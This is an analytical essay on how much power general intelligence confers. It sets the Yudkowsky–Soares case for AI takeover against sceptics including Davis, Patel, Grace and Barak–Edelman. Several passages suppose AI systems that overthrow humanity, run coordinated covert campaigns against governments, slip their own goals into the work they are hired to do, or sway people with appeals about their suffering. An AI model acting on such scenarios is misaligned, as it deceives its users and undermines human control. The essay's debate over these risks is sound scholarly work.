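# How much power general intelligence gives, and whether a capable agent could destroy itself

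## Intelligence, power and what is in dispute

Humans dominate other animals, and the usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that a machine more intelligent than humans would dominate humans in the same way. A good share of the forecasts about superhuman AI, meaning an AI system that clearly outperforms the best humans across most intellectual tasks, rest on that inference. Some predict human extinction and others a rapid series of cures and inventions, but both kinds assume that extra intelligence brings much more success.

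The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this inference in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book. They expect AI to eventually acquire whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and then to go further. They say this ingredient is poorly understood, but that their argument doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. That may be true of the prediction that machines will outdo humans at most mental work. But without a definition of "intelligent", it is harder to conclude that machines will also gain power over humans, because people use the word in at least three ways.

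### Three meanings of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and gets information back from an environment, which can be any situation, game or problem that responds to its actions. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

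Legg and Hutter then turned the definition into a formula, which gives an agent π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale with a maximum of 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer program could describe, and K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can play only one complex game, though it plays it superbly. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a test for it.

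A different definition treats intelligence as a kind of efficiency. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measured an agent's optimization power by how small a target it hits within the space of possible outcomes. Suppose 1,024 outcomes are possible and the agent brings about the one it likes best. It has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is ten bits of optimization power. A lone engineer and a ministry with a thousand staff might both hit that target, but most people would call the engineer more intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopted his definition for their work on whether AI could rapidly improve itself.

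Psychologists usually use the word more narrowly, for the mental ability that tests measure. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) described intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn quickly. Fifty-two academics signed this statement during the public dispute over the book *The Bell Curve*. They held that IQ tests measure this capability well and do not measure creativity, character or personality. An IQ is a position within a human population, with the average set at 100. Legg and Hutter point out that this makes it a poor measure for machines, some of which may outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

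### When the definition settles the question

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants in the world, whether it comes from thinking, money, authority, numbers or weapons. This is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) even defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then "intelligence gives power" is true by definition and can't be used to predict what a clever machine could do. That definition would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). A reader of Yudkowsky's post had already asked in 2008 what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power.

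Mathematical definitions help to separate an agent's skill from its position. Turner and colleagues assume an agent that always acts perfectly and ask how much it could get from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each place the agent might end up has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place can expect 1/2. An agent free to pick between two places and stay there can expect 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The second agent can expect more only because of its position, since both are equally skilful. Legg and Hutter do the reverse, averaging over situations and letting skill vary. What an agent achieves depends on both, so a high score on their formula means success on average across environments, but not necessarily in the one the agent is actually in.

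Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers yes gets the note. Without telling anyone, the questioner has decided to shoot a player who says yes in the thirteenth round. By then, any sensible player has learned to say yes every time. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live, but yes is still the intelligent answer given what a player knows at that point.

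Dividing results by resources lowers Stalin's measured intelligence, because his results required the labour of millions of people. The measurement then depends on what counts as a resource. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that wealth is outsourced intelligence, because someone who buys a phone is using the work of the engineers who designed it. An agent that uses resources efficiently can also still be weak if it has almost none.

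If intelligence means tested ability, whether it gives power is an empirical question. Researchers can measure people's IQ and compare it with how their lives turn out. Gottfredson's signatories reported that IQ is very strongly related to performance in education and military training, moderately to social competence, and modestly to keeping the law. In their account, a high IQ improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it. These findings cover only the human range, so they are limited evidence about minds far above it.

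General intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and plan well across many kinds of task, rather than skill at one. This definition leaves open whether such ability brings success in the world. An argument goes wrong if it changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. For example, a system does very well on hard problems in science and programming, people call it more intelligent than any human, and they conclude that it would get what it wanted. The conclusion may be right, but it needs evidence that the abilities tested bring success in the world.

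### Returns, headroom and affordances

The returns to intelligence are the extra success an agent gets from a given increase in intelligence, other things held fixed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrowed the idea from economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots helps little once the planes run out. Similarly, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

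Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful human can draw against even a superhuman player. Legg and Hutter note that looking five steps ahead is enough for that game but not for chess, where machines play far better than human champions. Chance can also limit headroom. In their game of guessing how many heads two fair coins will show, a child who always guesses one is right half the time, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. Large headroom does not guarantee large returns to intelligence. The best possible theory of particles may be far better than present ones, but thought alone does little to close the gap.

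An agent's affordances are the permissions and resources that let it act, such as access, rights, money, tools and trust. Amodei's imagined "powerful AI" has many of them. It can use a keyboard and the internet, order materials, and direct people and laboratory equipment. Without its internet connection, the system would be just as intelligent but much less able to act. Amodei also supposes millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Numbers and speed are sources of power in their own right, and they are part of the reason a forecast that starts from such a system is dramatic.

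### More intelligent at what, and than whom

People on both sides agree that intelligence is not a single quantity. Yudkowsky and Soares say so in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page of If Anyone Builds It (a scalar is a quantity that one number can express, like temperature). They also concede that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the familiar picture that ranks species on a single scale of intelligence.

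The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that ranking minds on a single line requires listing every kind of task, giving each a weight and adding up the results. About equally plausible sets of weights could give very different totals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than humans at others, with surprising errors even where it excels. Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by simplicity to produce one number. Simplicity is measured by the length of an environment's shortest description, which depends on the computer chosen. Switching computers changes that length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice, but a ten-bit difference would change a weight about a thousandfold.

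The phrase "more intelligent than us" still has a meaning. A machine that beat humans at everything would be more intelligent however we weighted the abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a fair reply to anyone who finds this reassuring: animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far outdo chimpanzees. The phrase is harder to apply when a machine is better than humans at some things and worse at others. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superhuman AI allows for a few tasks at which top humans stay ahead. If one of those were winning people's trust, or knowing when to wait, it could decide a contest, so the phrase has to come with a list of the abilities it covers.

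It also has to specify who "us" is. A system could outthink every individual human and still be less capable than humans organised into firms, armies and states. Yudkowsky and Soares reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system with which neither individuals nor groups can compete in any practically important domain. Under this definition, a superintelligence would outcompete humanity, so the dispute is about whether such a system can exist and how soon. They add that an AI might not need to be that capable to cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

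### The three positions and where they part

Yudkowsky and Soares think people underestimate how much power intelligence gives. They also think that humans are nowhere near the ceiling of intelligence, and that a mind well above ours could overpower us. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Patel, think people overestimate the power of intelligence, because power comes largely from technology, institutions and the cooperation of others. The self-destruction objection is that a highly capable agent could destroy or disable itself through errors of judgement, so capability does not guarantee lasting power.

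No single text states the self-destruction objection in full; its parts come from several authors. It is compatible with either of the other views. It requires treating judgement, which is choosing well under uncertainty and estimating one's own chances correctly, as separate from intelligence. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, treated judgement as the core of intelligence. On his usage, a highly intelligent agent with terrible judgement is close to a contradiction, but this again settles the question by definition rather than evidence. The objection concerns an agent that misjudges its chances, for example by putting its chance of success at 80% when attempts like its own succeed 30% of the time. The player shot in the thirteenth round is not an example, because that player chose well and was unlucky.

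The disagreement comes down to four questions.

- What does human success show? If humans dominate because of better individual brains, still better brains should extend the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors and enormously in power. That would put most of the credit on cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that generations built up and no individual could have invented alone. An AI trained on the written record of that culture would, however, inherit much of it at the start.
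- How far does skill offset fewer resources? A new AI system might begin with little money, no army and no legal standing. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a catalogue of sceptical arguments, includes the claim that humanity's numbers and diversity could overcome a much smarter AI.
- Where does thinking stop helping? Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could speed up the discovery of biology's basic tools tenfold or more. Both could be right, since headroom differs from task to task.
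- Does judgement keep pace with capability? If it does, an agent strong enough to seize power will also know when it is still too weak to try. If judgement lags, the agent may make its bid too early and fail, and how much harm the failure does to everyone else is a separate matter.

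## The case that the power of intelligence is underestimated

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate intelligence because the word brings the wrong picture to mind. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he says they think of book learning and imagine a brilliant chess player with no social life or a professor who would be helpless outside a university. That picture makes it sound sensible to say that success takes more than intelligence, that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that a machine would have nowhere to get money. Yudkowsky replies that charisma also comes from the brain, and that people used their intelligence to invent guns. They also used it to invent money, which works only because people keep believing in it.

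The essay lists promises that sound absurd for a single technology: a trip to Mars, a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and cures for obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity. Yudkowsky answers that humans have already used their intelligence to tame fire, cultivate wheat, build aeroplanes and eradicate smallpox, which is an equally odd collection.

### Professors and chimpanzees

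Yudkowsky makes the argument at more length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. Psychologists use the letter g for the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. Yudkowsky accepts that these scores correlate with real outcomes such as lifetime income, but g describes differences between humans, which he compares to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". He argues that the intelligence that matters for AI is what all humans have and lizards lack. Enthusiasm, social skill, musical talent and rationality all help people succeed, but they are all products of the brain, and a chimpanzee's brain isn't capable of running a company. Replacing Einstein with Bismarck, the nineteenth-century statesman, as the model of a great mind doesn't help, because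 the comparison is still between humans.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates this with two imaginary scales of intelligence. The first puts chimpanzees at 30, the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. The second, which Alexander thinks fits evolution and neuroscience better, puts them at about 60, 98 and 100. An AI that gained two points a year would take fifty years to get from average to Einstein on the first scale, but only one year on the second. His reason for preferring the second is that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, while the difference between an average person and Einstein is just ordinary human variation.

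This is a good answer to anyone who expects a superhuman AI to be excellent at algebra but bad with people. But it uses the word "intelligence" very broadly, since courage and patience also come from the brain and few people would call them intelligence.

Yudkowsky also groups forecasts by what they compare AI to. Some writers imagine AI as a human genius who patents inventions, makes money on the stock market or leads a political bloc. A hostile AI would then be about as dangerous as a hostile genius, which makes it a good fictional villain because the heroes can win. Other writers give AI the technology of a civilisation centuries ahead of ours, or compare it to a different species whose abilities look like magic. Yudkowsky considers all of these comparisons unreliable, but he asks why AI would advance all the way from amoeba to "village idiot" and then stop at human genius.

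### Finding options that rivals don't know about

Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. An observer who judged animals by their teeth and muscles would have dismissed the idea that these creatures could ever alter DNA, since fingers are far too big to handle it. Humans gained that ability through a long series of tools, each of which helped them make the next. In Yudkowsky's account, humans won by inventing new ways to compete, though they never matched lions in strength.

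Yudkowsky and Soares give another example in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface. Humans can go faster and deeper in machines they designed. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to a flexible way of learning. Someone new to a town can memorise the routes to work and the shops, or can study a map. Studying the map takes longer, but it also helps them find new routes or avoid traffic. Humans do more of this map-like learning than mice do. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature formal theory of what makes a mind general.

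An agent that learns in this way may defeat its rivals by a method they never considered. Alexander says that lions can neither understand what humans do nor respond to it. He raises the objection that lions would tear apart a lone human with no tools, and replies that a lone AI would have the whole of human civilisation around it to exploit. His example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified person who posted the design for Bitcoin on an internet forum and became a multibillionaire. But Nakamoto got rich because many people chose to adopt the design, and most clever ideas posted on forums earn nothing.

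The claim that a machine would win with a move nobody can foresee is hard to test. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. The example shows that we can forecast an outcome without forecasting every step. However, the passenger already knows that there is a road to the airport and that drivers like this one usually find it. Whether there is any way for a machine to overpower humanity is part of the dispute.

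### Learning more from the same evidence

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a mind could learn from very little data. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change, one each second, and each becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, which conveys one bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Scientists find that the bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and some suspect that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and by the third, physicists have a fair idea of the laws of motion in another universe.

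The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim creatures who are running our universe as a computer simulation. Humans study their psychology, talk their way onto the senders' network and build tiny machines in the senders' world. This takes humans half a billion years, but in the senders' time, three days have passed since they began to speak to us.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He accepts that one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore, at best, pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. Scientists need far more data than that, partly because they fail to think of the right hypothesis or can't work out what it predicts. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third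 frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that this passage is wrong, or at least misleading. Three frames are enough to estimate one acceleration. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling near the Earth's surface differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. A superintelligence might still think of general relativity, which is all that Yudkowsky strictly claims, but the apple would give it no reason to believe the theory. More intelligence reduces the amount of data needed, but it can't replace missing measurements. Even the geniuses in Yudkowsky's story have to make a major correction to their equations when the third picture arrives.

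### Speed, copies and memory

Machines could also have an advantage in speed, even without better ideas. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which they say fire at most about a hundred times a second. Transistors are therefore at least ten million times faster. They then assume that a machine needs a thousand transistor steps in sequence to match each signal from a neuron, which still makes it 10,000 times faster than a brain and lets it do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. They use the figure to illustrate what physics allows. It doesn't predict how much hardware a humanlike mind would need or when anyone could build one.

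A machine also needs no sleep. Its owner can add memory, which nobody can do to a brain, and can copy a trained system in far less time than it takes to train another human expert. The copies could then share what they learn. However, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that poor long-term memory may be holding AI back.

Speed doesn't improve the quality of a thought, and a chimpanzee that thought 10,000 times faster probably still couldn't do algebra. A fast mind would also have to wait for slow physical actions. Yudkowsky replies that the physical world isn't slow at every scale, since molecules interact within trillionths of a second or less. He expects a fast mind to build faster tools. Until it has them, it would still have to wait for deliveries and experiments.

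### Using ability to gain more ability

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than any human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement an AI would get from using its thinking to improve its own thinking.

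He explains the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k new neutrons. If k is below one, the reaction dies away, and if k is above one, it grows. The same arithmetic applies to improvements in an AI. If each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size, the total from the first one is

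$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

This comes to 2 when k is one half, and has no limit when k is one or more. The speed of growth also depends on the delay between rounds. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a few neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky adds that the reactor is only an illustration and that nothing about AI follows from it.

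He describes three possible outcomes.

- In a "fizzle", returns shrink quickly. Suppose the gain is the logarithm of the work put in. Then 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3 units, and adding those 3 to the original 1,000 raises the gain only to about 3.001. Millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve little more than one.
- In a "combustion", k is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth, and no single system matters much.
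- In an "explosion", one system rewrites its software or gets hold of much more hardware, and leaves everyone else behind before they can react.

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than not, partly because human evolution didn't slow down as it went. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this argument an extreme oversimplification. It is also based on natural selection, and engineers may find it easier or harder to improve intelligence.

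### The 2025 version

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies less on an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares still think rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, but they say their conclusion requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, whether quickly or slowly. They also think an AI might need to be far ahead of humans in only one or two respects.

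In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that more hardware won't always produce a smarter machine, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they see no reason for these limits to lie close to the human level. Human intelligence has many limits, and it still got people to the moon. *That Alien Message* contains an earlier version of this reply, which is that a supernova's power is also limited, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it.

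A review in Lawfare found the book's central thesis unproven. One open question, according to the review, was whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Writing out the argument in steps helps show where this doubt arises.

1. Humans have more power than any other animal, although many animals are stronger or faster. This is an observation.
2. Humans owe this power mainly to their brains, which produce social skill and planning as well as reasoning. This is an explanation of the observation. Nobody doubts that brains were necessary, but people disagree about how much of the credit belongs to culture.
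3. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and otherwise very similar. This is an observation.
4. Brains have limits that machines don't share, such as slow neurons and small skulls. This is an observation about hardware.
5. Machines can surpass humans by a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees. This is an extrapolation.
6. A machine that far ahead could turn its ability into power, even if it began with few resources. This is also an extrapolation.
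7. Such a machine could therefore overpower humanity. This conclusion is no more certain than premises 5 and 6.

### Is there a second gap?

The weakest step is the one to premise 5. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human brains contain no special engineering module. Our ancestors' brains got a little bigger and better at each stage, and at some point the results changed enormously. They call this a threshold effect. It explains how a modest change in brains could lead to a vast change in power, but it is poor evidence that a second vast change lies ahead. Once ice has melted, for example, warming the water by another degree does very little.

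Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what the human threshold was. It may have been communication, abstract thought, a mixture of several things or something no one has considered. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that brains improved smoothly and that the jump came when culture allowed learning to build up across generations. If so, humans removed a bottleneck that could only be removed once, and an AI trained on human writing starts with it already removed. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) credits the brain with social organisation and accumulated technology too. That may be right about the past, but it doesn't tell us what a still better brain would add.

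Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) defends the scale on which Einstein and the average person almost coincide by citing evolutionary work, numbers of neurons, brain structure and performance on various tasks. The first three measure what went into a mind rather than what it can do, and performance depends on which tasks we choose. If the task is to discover a new law of physics, chimpanzees and most people both score zero. The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that small differences between brains can have huge effects, so the small difference between Einstein and everyone else could matter a great deal too. We therefore can't infer from biology alone how much success a further improvement would bring.

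Some people deny that a second gap, between humans and machines, is possible. Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?* describes two views. On one, intelligence is a spectrum. There are things a chimpanzee could never learn even with a million years and excellent teachers, so there must be things humans could never learn either. On the other, human brains process information differently from animal brains and have no such ceiling, so no machine could have an idea that is permanently beyond us. Even if the second view is right, a machine would still have a large advantage if it could carry out in a week a plan that people needed ten years to understand.

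Premise 5 has some support that doesn't depend on chimpanzees. Machines already play chess far better than any human, so human ability isn't the upper limit for every task. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* suggests that physics may prevent the human brain from becoming much more powerful, but a machine needn't be made of neurons. Culture also changes much faster than genes do, so humans probably built a civilisation soon after their brains became good enough, which would put us near the bottom of the range of minds that can do it. Machines can therefore likely be much more intelligent than humans. This doesn't show that they would have the kind of power over us that we have over chimpanzees, who can't study their rivals or build machines to help against them.

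Yudkowsky and Soares could give up premise 5 and argue instead from speed, copying and a lead in a few important skills. They say that groups of humans have often come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and strategy, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the Spanish had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, so the example also shows that a large difference in power can arise without any difference in intelligence.

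## The case that the power of intelligence is overestimated

Most of the writers who think people overestimate the power of intelligence still expect AI to become very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman predicted in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that AI would pass humans at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They doubt that a machine with such abilities could use them to gain power over humanity.

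### Davis's objections to Bostrom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a human-level AI would probably go far beyond that level fairly soon, and might then take control of the world. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumed a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence was that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over the physical world, but Davis pointed out that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also expected the relation between a superintelligence and humans to be like that between humans and mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse.

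Davis's point about evolution shows that extra intelligence has brought very uneven benefits. That is a good reason to reject any rule that more intelligence always brings more power, but we can't infer from it whether the next increase would bring more power.

Davis also said that making a machine faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do for someone willing to wait ten times as long. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replied that saving time would be an enormous advantage. AI scientists whose only advantage over humans was thinking a million times faster could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Davis is right that a slow machine could eventually work out the same things, but in a contest the slower side doesn't have that extra time. MIRI conceded in a footnote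 that the need to build large equipment could hold such machines back and would also make them easier to monitor.

Davis thought that Bostrom credited intelligence with "virtual omnipotence". MIRI answered that Bostrom never claimed this and didn't need to, since humans are far from omnipotent and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

### Power that comes from other people

Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have given people the wrong idea of power, because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He says that outside games, power comes mostly from the authority and trust that persuade large numbers of people to work with someone. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel adds that physicists don't run the world. He grants that a machine could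 have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks has much to do with power.

One of Patel's readers asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma and a taste for risk may matter a great deal, but intelligence can still be important. Another reader said that a capable AI differs from a brilliant but powerless person because companies and governments are already building AI into the economy, the media and defence. Coding skill may bring a programmer little authority, but it gives organisations a reason to give an AI access to their computers. A third reader imagined an election in which one candidate could speak individually to every voter. These replies suggest that a capable machine might acquire trust and authority, but they don't show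 that it would.

Patel cites the economist Garett Jones for the claim that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Patel thinks this is because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. The cause could also run the other way, because rich countries have better schools and health care, which can raise test scores. Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

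This is still a forecast of enormous change. Patel argued in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay featured in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), that even people who expect human-level AI soon underestimate its effects. They imagine everyone with a clever assistant and forget that firms could copy and merge their AI workers. He was only 25% sure that he had roughly described how such firms would work. Outthinking rivals is also hard to separate from outcompeting them. One reader pointed out that Amazon outcompetes other shops partly because, as an organisation, it thinks very hard about its supply chain.

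### What a society can do and a genius can't

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares two imaginary people: Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, a present-day American of ordinary ability. Fetching water could take up most of Alice's day, while Bob can buy drinks shipped from other continents. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. His society also coordinates better. Alice's people might hold an occasional meeting of several tribes, whereas Bob has banks and instant messages. Barak and Edelman similarly say that Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on.

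Grace infers that a machine as smart as one human, with no society behind it, would achieve about as much as Alice, and that a machine twice as smart as any human would earn a larger share of the technology everyone can already buy, rather than get technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace estimates that anyone who expects a mind somewhat better than one person's to produce even better weapons is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

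That factor is very rough, and it overstates how much thinking a bomb required, because most of the project's workers built and ran the plants. But this also supports Grace's case, because a mind that could do all the physics would still have needed the plants.

Grace allows for an exception. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either, so the first machine that can is ahead of everyone put together, even though it is only slightly better than the best human. Her argument is therefore strong for projects that many people can divide among themselves but weak for problems that depend on one exceptional idea.

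### A machine that is already a collective

The main reply accepts Grace's history but draws the opposite conclusion. If humans owe their power to sharing and storing what they learn, a machine that does both better should become more powerful than humans. One of Patel's readers argued that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A copy starts with everything the original knows, whereas a human teacher can pass on only part of their knowledge. A commenter on a repost of Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals, with a physicist's understanding of nature and a politician's understanding of people. On this view, making up Grace's missing factor of a hundred thousand mainly requires enough computers.

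Grace accepts much of this. Her best guess is that AI will be better than humans at drawing on humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, so correcting the usual story about human success may make little difference to the conclusion. But she points out that people learn a lot by copying customs and working alongside others. A factory also contains its designers' knowledge, which even its owner may be unable to write down. An AI that had only read the internet would miss some of this knowledge, though it could learn it if people gave it the same opportunities as a human.

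Copies of an AI system probably make the same mistakes, so a hundred thousand of them may be less useful than a hundred thousand people with different training. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that talk of AI systems as a collective seems to assume a central body that keeps an up-to-date model of the world and directs them all. Copies could probably write software together without such a body, but they would find it much harder to run a secret campaign against several governments. People can also limit how many copies run or stop them from exchanging messages, though these measures would do little if a machine's power came from one brilliant mind.

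The sceptics' best remaining point is that a person's power depends heavily on having a job, being a citizen and being listened to, as well as on knowledge. Other people grant these things, and they may refuse to grant them to a machine. Without legal rights, an AI would find it harder to trade or take part in politics. Its owners would probably sell its work and keep the money. Employers would also have a reason to prefer humans, or simpler software, as long as they couldn't check the AI's goals.

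A machine might get around some of these barriers and gain a good deal of influence even in a society that refuses to give it rights. Grace suggests that an AI hired to write advertisements could write ones that also slightly served its own goals. She also imagines AI systems that own no property and have no vote, but speak so movingly about their suffering that people are constantly tempted to give them power.

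### People with AI tools

Sceptics also object to comparing AI with humans who have no AI. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes pictures, which would be far faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms that both have AI engineers and advisers, one led by a human and the other by an AI. They think this is the comparison that matters, because an AI that tried to take control would face people with the best tools of the time.

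Chess is a difficult case for this view. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman report in a footnote that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, presumably because the human no longer helps. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a human chess player can now hardly do better than copy the machine. They attribute this to the slowness of human thought, which they consider irrelevant to most real work. Where speed matters, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the cause, humans should remain useful partners wherever there is time to think.

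Grace lists some advantages that an AI agent might have over a person with an AI tool. It may be impossible to build a tool as capable as the agent. The agent can also keep the final goal in mind during every part of a task, and it doesn't lose time consulting a tool. Grace thinks this lost time matters little for big decisions. Someone quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial choice has time to use a calculator.

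This argument assumes that the tools serve the people who use them. An adviser that secretly shared the rival AI's aims would make its user weaker. Barak and Edelman want people to rely on AI with only short-term goals, which would have no reason to plot against them. They also suggest that a complex system could explain its reasoning to a much simpler one, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. But their case requires short-term systems to be about as useful as systems that pursue long-term goals. If the long-term systems were much better, a firm or country that refused to use them would fall behind.

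### Long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect the two kinds of system to stay close. They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with software or a design for a bridge. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. They argue that extra processing power helps less as plans reach further ahead, because the world contains huge numbers of people who are hard to predict, and small uncertainties grow. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

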